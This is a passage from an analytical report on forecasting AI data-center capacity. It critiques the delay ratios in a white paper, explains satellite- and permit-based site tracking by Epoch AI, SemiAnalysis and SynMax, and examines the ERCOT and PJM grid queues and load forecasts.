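*The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), a white paper from Oxford's Smith School and the financial services company Marex, seems to offer evidence from more of the world. It compares "expected" with "delivered" capacity in four markets.

| Market | Expected | Delivered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, main markets | More than 3,000 MW under construction | 1,748.5 MW in 2024 | 58% |
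| Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin | 467 MW forecast for 2024 | 244 MW by the end of September 2024 | 52% |
| Europe | 937 MW of expected new supply | 655 MW | 70% |
| Asia-Pacific | 4,200 MW a year, averaged from a projection to 2030 | 1,600 MW in 2024 | 38% |

The North American ratio divides the capacity added in a year by the capacity under construction, some of which was not due to open that year. If developers started data centers at a steady pace and each took exactly two years to build, half of the capacity under construction in January would open by December, so the ratio would be 50% without any delays. The ratio would also fall whenever developers started more projects, even if every project opened on time.

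This row covers only the main markets tracked by the real-estate firm CBRE. Those markets had 6.9 GW at the end of 2024. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, gives 10.9 GW for the first half of 2026, a gain of about 4 GW in 18 months. Goldman Sachs counts 10.7 GW of US additions in the first 15 of those months, so a delay rate for CBRE's main markets would leave out much of the country's construction.

For the five European cities, the paper compares a full-year forecast for 2024 with nine months of openings. At the same pace, the year would have ended with about 325 MW, or 70% of the forecast. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a few large openings in the last quarter would change it considerably. A full-year count would have given a usable realization rate, and the paper appeared in April 2026, more than a year after the forecast period ended.

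The row for Europe as a whole is labeled "cross year". Its sources were published in early 2025 and cover the capacity expected that year, so the 937 MW is probably the forecast for 2025 and the 655 MW is the amount that opened in 2024. If so, the 70% measures expected growth. A market that planned to add 43% more than the year before would have the same ratio even if every project opened on schedule.

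The Asia-Pacific ratio has the weakest basis. Ansar and colleagues take JLL's projection that capacity will grow from 32 GW to 57 GW by 2030, spread the increase evenly over about six years, and compare the result with another firm's count for 2024. JLL published the projection in 2026, so it does not record what developers had promised for 2024. Spreading the increase evenly also overstates how much capacity a growing market adds in the early years. At a constant growth rate, the first year would add about 3.2 GW instead of 4.2 GW.

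The table can support the claim that developers have more capacity planned or under way than they open in a year, but not a discount of 30%, 42%, 48% or 62%. The simple average of the four ratios is about 55%, close to the "half" in the headlines, but this does not confirm Sightline Climate's forecast.

The white paper's text does not provide separate support either. Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) presents the delays as a result of the new research, but the white paper cites Sightline Climate for its statement that half of the projects due in 2026 may be late. A forecaster who averaged the Oxford and Sightline figures would count one estimate twice.

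The paper also lists Stargate under "outright cancellations", because by mid-2025 its backers had reduced their immediate goal to one small data center, but two buildings at Abilene were running by the end of that year. Marex, which funded the research program and employs Wolf, serves commodity traders, who have a direct interest in whether demand for copper and gas arrives late.

### Larger pipelines and later years

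For dates beyond 2026, the size of the announced total depends even more on who compiles it. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW in the US pipeline at the end of 2025, according to Munis (2026), in *A bend in the trajectory*. Synergy Research Group's list, described in Fierce Network's *AI demand pushes US data center capacity toward a doubling by 2029*, has about 45 GW of planned US capacity. Synergy counts IT power, which converts to only 54 to 63 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4. A 50% discount means little unless the list is named, because it would leave 121 GW of Wood Mackenzie's total but only about 30 GW of Synergy's, measured as facility power.

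Wood Mackenzie analyst Ben Hertz-Shargel told Munis that only a third of the projects were under active development and that many of the others would never be built. A third of the gigawatts would be about 80 GW, but the active projects could be larger or smaller than average. The one-third share also has no completion date attached, so it cannot be used as a realization rate for any particular year.

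New additions to the pipeline fell to 25 GW in the fourth quarter of 2025, half the third-quarter figure. This was a slowdown in announcements, not in construction. Hertz-Shargel thought companies were turning to the projects they already had, which could raise the share they finish. The slowdown may also have been brief or limited to the United States. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) found 84 new proposals of more than 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026 and described activity as still at historic levels.

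Political risk could raise attrition among the later projects. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned capacity faces new risk after the November midterm elections. That is slightly more than the total capacity on Sightline Climate's worldwide list from February. However, capacity at risk could still be built, and much of it may never have been likely to open.

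The investment bank Jefferies found that 8.9 GW of data centre capacity became operational in 2025, against demand of 21.1 GW, according to editorji's *AI-driven data centre demand far outstrips supply despite record hyperscaler spending* (2026). The ratio, 42%, is the share of customer demand that was met. It is not a realization rate, because developers had not necessarily promised to build everything customers wanted. The comparison is better evidence that finished data centres will find tenants than that announced ones will be late.

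*Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts more than 50 GW of new capacity in 2027, while the investor Brad Gerstner guessed about 25 GW. SemiAnalysis counts more than 24 GW in advanced construction at just 40 campuses, all due that year. If those sites open on time, they alone would account for almost all of Gerstner's estimate.

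## Site-by-site tracking from satellite images and permits

SemiAnalysis had to look at each of the 40 campuses it counted as in advanced construction. Epoch AI does similar work in public. Its researchers find sites through news reports, filings and satellite images, estimate how much power each site can use, and date the buildings as they go up. SynMax, a satellite analytics company, tracks sites for paying customers, as SemiAnalysis does.

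### Estimating power from outside

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data center indicates how much power the servers inside can draw. Epoch AI uses two formulas:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units also remove. Researchers count the units in a high-resolution image and estimate the capacity of each from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 MW.

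The result can be badly wrong if the researchers misidentify the equipment. At Fairwater, Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, too much for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building's IT power at 369 MW.

Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling units outside, so the first formula does not work for them. Air-quality permits can help, because they list backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches a site's peak power. But the largest AI sites increasingly install much less backup than that, so an estimate based on generators alone can be too low.

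A disclosed chip count gives a more reliable estimate. In September 2025, xAI's Colossus 2 site in Memphis had 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. A filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent company, later gave 210 MW for the first group of chips there. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to be server power and adds other IT equipment to get 239 MW of IT power.

The cooling model's results were between 77% and 118% of other estimates, where Epoch AI had them for comparison. The researchers had tuned the model on the same data, so errors at other sites are probably larger. Epoch expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is about 360 to 700 MW for a site estimated at 500 MW. Some of these errors cancel out in a total for many sites, but an error in a shared assumption, such as the cooling overhead, does not.

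Images also do not show what a building is for. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed six buildings from its estimate for Prometheus, Meta's site in Ohio, after an industry expert said they did not hold the AI chips Epoch had assumed. This lowered its estimate of the site's planned compute from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100e.

### Dating each phase

Epoch AI dates the start of construction to the first visible land clearing. Free, low-resolution images are available about every three days, although clouds can hide the site. Sharp images are available less regularly. Epoch AI applies the 150-day rule for finished roofs by default but allows longer if the cooling and power equipment is still missing.

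Researchers depart from this rule when they have better evidence. At Abilene, a state filing gave the completion date for the second building's data halls. In March 2026, fewer cars were parked outside the third and fourth buildings than outside the first two, which suggested the newer pair was not yet in full use.

In March 2026, Abilene's last building looked roughly like the third building had in September 2025. Epoch AI assumed that the last building would also take seven months from that stage to start running, and estimated a start in early November. Epoch AI has since moved the third building's start from April to late May, which lengthens the interval to eight months, so the same method would now put the last building's start in late November.

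Some estimated completion dates already allow for delay. At the Stargate site in Milam County, Texas, a typical construction time would put completion around January 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* uses the end of 2028 instead, partly because delays are more likely than speedups. A forecaster who added another year for slippage would probably count the same risk twice. For the Shackelford site, Epoch AI takes the construction completion date in a state filing and adds six months for installation and testing, which leaves no allowance for late construction.

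### How the forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power. The table compares those dates with Epoch AI's later estimates, including those in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Facility power is IT power multiplied by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 to 1.4, except at Abilene, where the building estimates give facility power directly.

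| Site | Forecast date for 1 GW | Later estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | 1.1–1.3 GW on March 23 | About 2 months late |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | 1.1–1.3 GW on June 15 | About 4 months late |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | 0.8–0.9 GW on June 14 | Below 1 GW |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | 0.8–0.9 GW in late 2026 | Below 1 GW |
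| Abilene (Oracle) | July 2026 | 1.2 GW on November 1 | About 4 months late |

No site reached 1 GW on time, even though the forecasts were made only two to eight months ahead. Three sites reached it late, by about three months on average. With compute at the largest site doubling every seven months, a three-month delay is equivalent to a discount of about a quarter. The forecasts for the other two sites were wrong about size as well as timing. Fairwater Atlanta has reached its full estimated capacity without passing 1 GW, and the estimate for Prometheus now includes six fewer buildings.

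Five sites are a small sample, and both the forecasts and the outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates. The record was also better for the year as a whole. Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100e in 2026 and now estimates 1.475 million.

At Fairwater Wisconsin, both the schedule and the plan changed. In September 2025, Microsoft said the site would open in early 2026 with three buildings (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, 2025). Epoch AI forecast a first phase in March 2026 and completion in September 2027. The first building opened slightly late, on April 16, 2026, and the second should follow in February 2027. But by May 2026, crews were regrading land to the northwest for nine more buildings with a new design.

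Epoch AI expects those nine buildings in May 2028, assuming two years of construction. They account for two-thirds of the campus's planned 2,263 MW of IT power. Microsoft was still expanding the site after the 2025 pause in construction, but most of the planned capacity depends on buildings that had barely been started.

### What the inclusion rule leaves out

Epoch AI's inclusion rule in effect sets p, the probability of completion in the earlier formula, to zero for planned sites where construction has not started or completion seems unlikely. It sets p to one for every other site, because the database lists the full planned capacity. The rule removes many speculative projects, but it also removes the expected capacity of projects that might still succeed. If companies announce ten 1 GW sites, each with a 30% chance of completion, the expected capacity is 3 GW, but the database will include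 none of it until construction begins.

The rule leaves out projects that have not broken ground, so a total for 2029 or 2030 is closer to a minimum than to a forecast. Epoch AI expects the five sites with the most planned power to all be complete by the end of 2028.

Undiscovered sites add much more uncertainty than the error for a typical site. Epoch AI estimates that it covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so the world total could be 1.3 to 3.3 times the tracked total. Scaling up the tracked total does not provide an independent estimate, because Epoch AI calculates its coverage from chip sales and the result would reproduce the chip-sales figure.

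Coverage also changes over time. Epoch AI estimated it at 26% for the end of March 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites for September. Such a rise could increase the tracked total by about 70% even if nobody installed new chips. The histories of individual sites are therefore a better measure of growth than the tracked total.

These gaps matter less for the largest sites, because Epoch AI searches for those first and a gigawatt campus is difficult to hide. The database is therefore better evidence about the world's largest site than about total capacity worldwide.

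### Build times and the largest sites to 2028

In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reaching 1 GW takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction. The one-year figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, which took more than 15 months according to Epoch AI's later dates. New Carlisle took about 25 months and Abilene about 29. The median is 2 to 2.5 years.

A fast first phase does not guarantee later phases will be as quick. SemiAnalysis thought Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt three months after its first 200 MW, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. It took about eight months, by Epoch AI's dates.

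Build times also depend on when the count starts and ends. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives 12 months for Abilene's first two buildings, from the start of vertical construction to the announcement that they were operational. Epoch AI counts 16 months for the first building alone, because it starts with land clearing and ends when the building is fully operational. A forecast that applied Cleanview's 12 months to a site where crews have only begun to clear land would be at least four months too early.

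The record for compute at a single site doubles about every seven months (growth of 3.3 times a year). Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled only every ten months since mid-2024 (growth of 2.3 times a year). Compute is growing faster because chips are doing more work per watt, so a forecaster who applied the power trend to compute would underestimate its growth.

The compute trend comes from only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their sizes and dates within plausible errors, most of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every 5 to 10 months. At those rates, a three-month delay is equivalent to a discount of 19% to about 33%.

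In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, would become the largest site in November 2027, with 3.5 million H100e, and that Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, would pass it in January 2028, with 3.7 million. If Cedar Rapids slipped by two months, the largest site at the end of 2027 would have about 2 million H100e instead.

Known projects fall well behind the trend after that. Extending the seven-month doubling to the end of 2028 gives a single site of about 17 million H100e. The Stargate campus in New Mexico, one of the largest planned, would have 5.1 million, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. The inclusion rule probably explains only part of the gap, because a campus due to reach that scale by the end of 2028 would normally have broken ground already. Unless construction gets much faster, growth in the size of the largest site will probably slow in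 2028. Developers could still use more compute for a training run by linking several sites.

### SynMax and the 40% estimate

On April 16, 2026, the Financial Times published an analysis in which SynMax found that almost 40% of US data-center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule (PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*). The figure covers projects due in 2026 that were likely to be more than three months late. SynMax looks for milestones such as cleared land and foundations, then compares them with permits, public statements and interviews (Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*).

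The figure is a share of projects, not of capacity. If the late projects are of average size, at most about 60% of the capacity due in 2026 will open on schedule, which is close to Goldman Sachs' expectation for the coming year.

OpenAI, Oracle and SB Energy (the SoftBank subsidiary building the Milam site) denied that their projects were late. The dispute over Shackelford depends partly on what the developer, Vantage, promised. Tom's Hardware reported that the whole 1.4 GW campus was due in the second half of 2026. But according to Epoch AI, Vantage had given late 2026 as the delivery date for the first building only, and "delivery" meant handing the building over to the tenant, not running chips in it.

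In early April, images showed six cleared plots at Shackelford and signs of development on one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. By September 4, five buildings had complete roofs and crews appeared to be installing cooling equipment at three, but Epoch AI still counted no operating capacity.

The site was progressing rapidly but looked unlikely to provide compute in 2026. Counting 150 days from the September image gives early February 2027 for the first buildings, if cooling and power are ready. The state filing lists construction of the first building as finishing that month, and adding Epoch AI's extra six months moves its first full operation to August. A forecaster of training compute needs the later date, because OpenAI could still wait most of a year to use a building that Vantage hands over roughly on time.

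There is no comparable later image to settle the dispute over Milam. In March, Epoch AI saw steel framing and roofing on the first building, and regulatory filings indicated delivery by October. The first building could meet that schedule even if the full 1.2 GW is still years away.

SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (June 2026) reports more mixed results. It compares construction progress with dates from companies' earnings guidance or from IIR Energy, a partner that tracks projects. Several projects due in the next few quarters were ahead of public expectations, but about 4.5 GW of capacity had moved to late 2027.

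SynMax doubts that the later date will hold. Half of the projects originally due in the fourth quarter of 2025 had cleared land by June 2024, about 18 months earlier, but many of those due in the fourth quarter of 2027 had not done so by the same stage. This is a useful warning sign, but we can't convert it into a discount because SynMax does not say how many of the earlier projects opened on time.

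### The SemiAnalysis stage test

SemiAnalysis relies more heavily on documents. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest stage when it has at least two, and preferably all three, of secured land, a defined power source, and approved permits. They also look for orders of equipment with long delivery times.

The test excludes projects such as Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus whose developer promised 300 MW in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no physical progress in satellite images and no news since the announcement. A project can pass the test before construction starts, which Epoch AI's rule doesn't allow, so the test can identify likely capacity earlier. But it depends on judgments about paperwork, such as whether a power plan is firm enough to count.

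SemiAnalysis cites the small six-month revisions described in the previous section as evidence for its method, but those figures cover only capacity expected by the end of 2026. A project that slips from 2027 to 2029 does not affect them, and new projects can offset delays in others. Three cases show more clearly what the firm can detect.

The first concerns a 300 MW campus in New Jersey for Nebius, an AI cloud company. In March 2025, the campus's developer, DataOne, planned to have 25 MW ready by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. The shell went up quickly, but suppliers delivered some equipment late and installation took longer than planned. In September, an executive said delivery of the full 50 MW building was imminent, but images showed chillers for only half of it.

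SemiAnalysis estimates that the first 25 MW arrived around October and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. The realization rate at the end of 2025 was therefore only 25%, even though the first two phases were just three to five months late. Construction still took only 10 or 11 months, which is fast by industry standards, so the delays came more from an unrealistic schedule than from slow building.

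Core Scientific, which provides data centers to the cloud company CoreWeave, had said it would deliver 250 MW by the end of 2025. It then reported problems with permits, design changes for new Nvidia chips, and weather. An image of its campus in Denton, Texas, on October 29, 2025, showed several buildings without chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned clients of a delay before CoreWeave reported its earnings. Epoch AI's data support that warning, showing about 40,000 H100e at Denton at the end of 2025 and 130,000 by late February 2026. Much of the capacity therefore arrived in the two months after the deadline.

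Oracle's Stargate campus in New Mexico could lose far more time. Its original plan relied on two on-site gas plants, each designed to emit just under 250 tons of pollution a year, the limit that triggers stricter rules. State regulators found that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells with much lower emissions.

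The fuel cells still need gas from a pipeline that hasn't been built. In March the state refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review instead of the faster approval the pipeline company had requested. SemiAnalysis moved its estimate for first power from 2027 to 2029. But on June 10 Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027.

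Satellite images alone would not have revealed this problem. Cleanview found no vertical construction in April, seven months after work began. By June 22, Epoch AI saw structural work on the main buildings and considered the progress consistent with completion in 2028. Both trackers could be right about the buildings, but without gas, the completed buildings would add no compute. The disagreement affects up to 1,750 MW of IT power in a forecast for the end of 2028.

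The case also shows a weakness in the stage test. The campus had land and a proposed power source, so it could arguably have passed by meeting two of the three requirements and still be delayed by about two years. Forecasters should probably count a power source as missing if its gas supply hasn't been approved.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

Anyone can compare the New Mexico dates with regulators' records and the Core Scientific dates with the company's earnings reports. But SemiAnalysis keeps its full site list and much of its method private, and it chose which cases to publish. Without a complete list of its past forecasts, outsiders cannot tell how often it predicted a delay that did not happen or missed one that did. Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe their forecast of 1.7 GW for CoreWeave at the end of 2026 as successful, but they were writing in June, when the forecast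 matched the company's guidance but could not yet be checked against the result.

SynMax offers its company-by-project comparisons to subscribers, so the public cannot recalculate the 40% or see which promised dates SynMax used. Its thermal drone flights can detect heat from a running data center, which would help distinguish it from one that is finished but not yet running. The companies that deny delays are also hard to check when they say a campus is on schedule but don't publish dates for each building.

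Epoch AI publishes its data and many of its calculations, so its missed forecasts are easy to find. It cannot see how tenants divide a site, because rental agreements are often secret. Its capacity figure also does not measure actual use. Epoch AI estimates that power consumption averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

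## Grid operators' records of requested and actual load

Grid operators have meter readings that show how much power many data centers draw, which satellite images can't reveal even when a site looks finished. They also keep lists of the connections developers have requested and publish forecasts that discount those requests. Two operators, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and PJM, have especially useful records. ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas. PJM covers all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., and had about 40% of US data centers in 2025, according to Mooney (2025), *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*.

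### How a request enters the queue

In Texas, a developer asks the local utility for a connection, and the utility passes requests of 75 MW or more to ERCOT. ERCOT counts a request in its queue before anyone has studied whether the grid can serve it. In April 2026, ERCOT had 445.8 GW of requests for connection by 2033 (ERCOT, 2026).

| Stage | GW | Share of queue |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 | 72% |
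| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Connection requirements met | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed energized | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Most of the requests are new and their dates have not yet arrived, so the 1.3% energized share is not a realization rate. According to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, the queue held 63 GW at the end of 2024 and about 226 GW in November 2025. In March 2026, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) reported another 137 submissions totaling roughly 140 GW. A queue growing this fast would have a tiny energized share even if developers eventually built everything in it.

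Not all the data centers behind these requests will be built, partly because many requests are duplicates. Applying for a connection costs little compared with building a data center, and developers often can't tell in advance which utility will supply power soonest, so it makes sense to apply in several places and build in one. Energy Central, summarizing a Latitude Media article, attributes many of the Texas requests to large cloud companies comparing sites.

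If a company wants one 1 GW campus and applies for a grid connection at four sites, the queue grows by 4 GW. When the campus opens, only 25% of the requested capacity exists, although the company has built everything it intended to. A forecaster who counts the company's plans from its own announcements should not discount them by 75%.

### What deposits and paperwork remove

Fees and deposits discourage developers who have neither money nor a tenant, but they have less effect on a large cloud company, which can afford to hold places in several queues. A deposit is therefore better evidence that a developer intends to build somewhere than that it will build at a particular site.

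ERCOT's Batch Zero, a one-time study of many large requests together, shows how much requested load paperwork requirements can remove. To enter, a project needed a dynamic model, which simulates how the site would respond to grid disturbances, and an existing technical study that met ERCOT's rules. *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026) gave preliminary results as of July 28.

| Status | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
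| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

Base load here means projects with enough completed studies to keep their full requested capacity. ERCOT will calculate how much studied load the grid can supply in each year from 2028 to 2032.

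The two document requirements removed 59% of the requested gigawatts. ERCOT defers excluded projects to a later batch, so this reduction is not attrition. Some developers may have been slow with their paperwork. Of the first 290 dynamic models that ERCOT reviewed, only about 18% were acceptable as submitted, and developers have 24 days to fix a faulty one.

The results also depend on whether we count projects or capacity, because larger requests tend to be less advanced. Base-load projects are 22% of the projects but only 13% of the gigawatts, since they average about 430 MW and projects without a qualifying study average 870 MW.

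Some projects must meet stricter tests to qualify as base load. Depending on how a project enters the study, its developer may have to attest that it has a customer, has ordered long-lead equipment and has signed binding construction contracts. These requirements resemble the stage tests that private trackers use, but ERCOT can ask for the purchase orders and inspect the site. The requirements probably remove more duplicate requests than deposits do, because ordering transformers for four sites costs much more than holding four places in a queue. ERCOT also requires developers to disclose substantially similar requests.

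### ERCOT's forecast for 2032

ERCOT's preliminary long-term forecast, published in April 2026, puts peak demand at 367,790 MW in 2032. Its base forecast for the same year is about 111,318 MW (Sinha, 2026, *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth*). The base forecast covers ordinary economic growth, electric vehicles and large customers already connected. The other 256 GW comes from new large and medium loads that utilities reported, most of them data centers.

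Peak demand on ERCOT's system in July 2026 was only 91,134 MW, according to its monthly operational overview. ERCOT acknowledged the preliminary forecast was probably too high, and told its regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, that it had concerns about using the figures for planning. State rules allow the forecast to be adjusted if past realization rates or other independent evidence support doing so (Texas Scorecard).

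In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the commission two ways to make that adjustment. One was to use a historical realization rate. ERCOT had asked about large loads in 2025 and would calculate how many of the computing facilities due to energize by March 1, 2026, had done so. The other was to replace the utilities' figures with the Batch Zero forecast.

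The realization rate would be closer to what an AI forecaster needs, since it covers only computing facilities and compares promises with outcomes, but the notice gives no value for it. A forecaster would also need to know whether the rate counts projects or megawatts. The rate applies to a single deadline, so a facility that energized in April 2026 would count as a failure even though it would be available in 2027.

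On June 18, the commission adopted the Batch Zero option that ERCOT had recommended, basing the forecast on base load (ERCOT). This option filters projects by how far they have advanced but does not estimate how many of the remaining ones will be late, so some further discount is appropriate.

ERCOT expected to have the adjusted forecast by mid-August, but on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking connections. ERCOT postponed the final classifications and recommended delaying the forecast until they were ready. It issued conditional classifications on September 3, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026), and scheduled its audit report for December 10, a week before a commission meeting. The adjusted forecast is therefore still unavailable in early December.

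Using the preliminary eligibility figures, adding all 65 GW of base load to the 2032 base forecast gives a rough total of about 176 GW, or 201 GW if the undecided projects also qualify. Both totals could be too high, because some base-load projects may already be running and few sites draw all the power they request. Even the larger total is only 55% of the preliminary forecast.

The audit was also a shared cause of delay for individual sites. ERCOT stopped approving data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more for energization until it had verified their eligibility. Seventeen large loads, with planned peak demand of 6,608 MW over five years, had completed every other ERCOT step.

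After 2026, ERCOT's forecast will include only large loads with a signed interconnection agreement that meets new state requirements (ERCOT). The forecast total may therefore drop in 2027 even if developers haven't cancelled any projects.

### The 2025 adjustment

ERCOT also reduced the utilities' forecasts in 2025, using historical data on large loads, according to RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025). The totals for 2027 and 2031 come from S&P Global, and those for 2030 come from Utility Dive. The last column below compares growth above 85.5 GW, the record at the time.

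| Forecast year | Reported by utilities (GW) | Adjusted by ERCOT (GW) | Cut in total | Cut in growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 130 | 115 | 12% | 34% |
| 2030 | 208 | 138 | 34% | 57% |
| 2031 | 218 | 150 | 31% | 51% |

The cuts to total demand look moderate because the totals include existing demand. ERCOT removed more than half of the growth expected by 2030. The last column is the one to use for forecasting new data centers, though it is only approximate because the growth includes other customers.

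The consultancy Ascend Analytics was more pessimistic and forecast 120 GW for 2030. It assumed that 55.4% of proposed loads would succeed and that many would be late. Applying the 55.4% success rate to the growth alone would give about 153 GW, so delays and other assumptions must account for the other 33 GW of Ascend's cut, which is more than a third of the total reduction.

S&P Global reports that a commissioner questioned ERCOT at length about "the math" behind its lower forecast before the commission approved it.

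### Metered load at approved sites

ERCOT also compares the power it has approved large customers to use with the power they have drawn. The metered figure below is the sum of each site's highest reading, whenever it occurred. The earlier rows come from ERCOT's *LLI Queue Status Update* (2023, 2024).

| Date | Approved to energize (MW) | Highest metered use (MW) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 3,077 | 2,528 | 82% |
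| September 2024 | 5,496 | 3,282 | 60% |
| April 2026 | 9,100 | 5,900 | 65% |

The ratio fell when ERCOT approved a lot of new capacity, probably because the new sites had not yet filled up. By April 2026, metered use exceeded all the capacity approved by September 2024. Newer sites accounted for some of that use, but the increase suggests that much of the 2024 gap between approved capacity and metered use was due to delay. A forecaster who treated 60% as a permanent limit would have been too pessimistic.

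The ratio of actual to approved load also depends on which peak is used. The March 2026 status update gives 9,042 MW of approved load but a monthly peak of only 3,883 MW, or 43%. That peak is the sum of each site's highest reading that month. The highest combined reading at any one moment was 3,801 MW. The slides date both peaks to March 2025, which may be a misprint. If the date is correct, part of the gap between approved and actual load reflects a year of additional approvals.

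The all-time peak is usually more informative than the combined peak for estimating compute. A data center that once drew 200 MW had enough equipment to use 200 MW, even if it ran at half that level last month. The combined peak matters more to a grid operator planning for a hot afternoon.

### PJM's firm and non-firm load

PJM discounts requests according to how strongly the customer has committed. It classes load as firm if it is backed by a signed electric service obligation or construction commitment, and non-firm otherwise. For its 2026 forecast, PJM let only firm load affect its capacity auction, in which it buys the right to call on power plants in future years.

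PJM then limits how quickly and how fully it assumes each data center will use its connection. Mooney lists a minimum of 36 months to reach full demand and a utilization rate of 70% of requested capacity, unless the utility can support a higher figure. This rate is power drawn as a share of power requested, not the chip utilization in the training formula.

Suppose a company requests 1,000 MW in eastern Pennsylvania and connects at the start of 2028. If the load is firm and grows steadily, PJM's rules count 233 MW in the forecast after one year, 467 MW after two and 700 MW after three. If the load is non-firm, PJM counts none of it before 2030, as with all non-firm load in that zone. From 2030 PJM applies a 50% cut, so the forecast includes at most 350 MW at the end of that year.

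PJM reviewed published forecasts of US data-center growth and its own share of the market, and concluded that they supported up to about 30 GW of growth in its region between 2025 and 2030. Non-firm requests far exceeded the room left under that limit, so PJM scaled them down further to fit.

If a company applies for the same campus in Ohio, Texas and Georgia, no single utility can easily tell which request is real, but a national limit on total growth still removes most of the excess. The limit also makes PJM's forecast less independent. The sources Mooney lists for it include Deloitte, McKinsey and BloombergNEF, so a forecaster who used PJM's figures to check one of those firms' forecasts would partly be checking that forecast against itself.

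The rules vary between utilities. For example, PJM accepted the non-firm total from American Electric Power (AEP) because AEP had already cut the requests by more than 50%. Cutting that total by another half would discount the same requests twice.

PJM published the resulting forecast in January 2026. Power Magazine's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* reports that the expected summer peak for 2028 fell by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, from the previous year's forecast. Only part of the cut comes from discounting data centers, because PJM also changed its assumptions about the economy and electric vehicles. For 2026, large loads accounted for about half of the reduction that PJM attributed to these causes.

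The reduction shrinks to 1,630 MW in 2031, and PJM raised its expected growth rate over the next decade from 3.1% to 3.6% a year. This pattern looks more like projects being delayed than being dropped, but part of it may arise because PJM applies different tests to near and distant years.

### PJM's forecast against actual use

PJM (2026) compares its 2025 forecast of large-load demand with readings from utilities, in a report it plans to update every May. Four zones have both a forecast and a reading for the July 2025 peak.

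| Zone | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| AEP (Ohio and nearby states) | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

Actual data center use was 8% above the forecast in zones that account for 98% of the large-load demand PJM had forecast across its region, so the missing zones could not change the result much. Boyd (2026) cautions in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecast may include customers other than data centers. If so, PJM underestimated data center use by more than 8%.

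This is good evidence against discounting a grid operator's near-term forecast again without a specific reason. But Georgia Power's demand was well below its forecast, so the result does not apply to every utility.

It is also weak evidence about 2028 or 2030. PJM made the forecast only months before July 2025, when many of the data centers in it were already running. An operator can predict that total accurately and still be wrong about additions. The forecast also predates PJM's firm and non-firm rules, which PJM published in July 2025. The July 2026 readings will be the first summer test of a forecast that used those rules.

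### Three ratios that are easy to confuse

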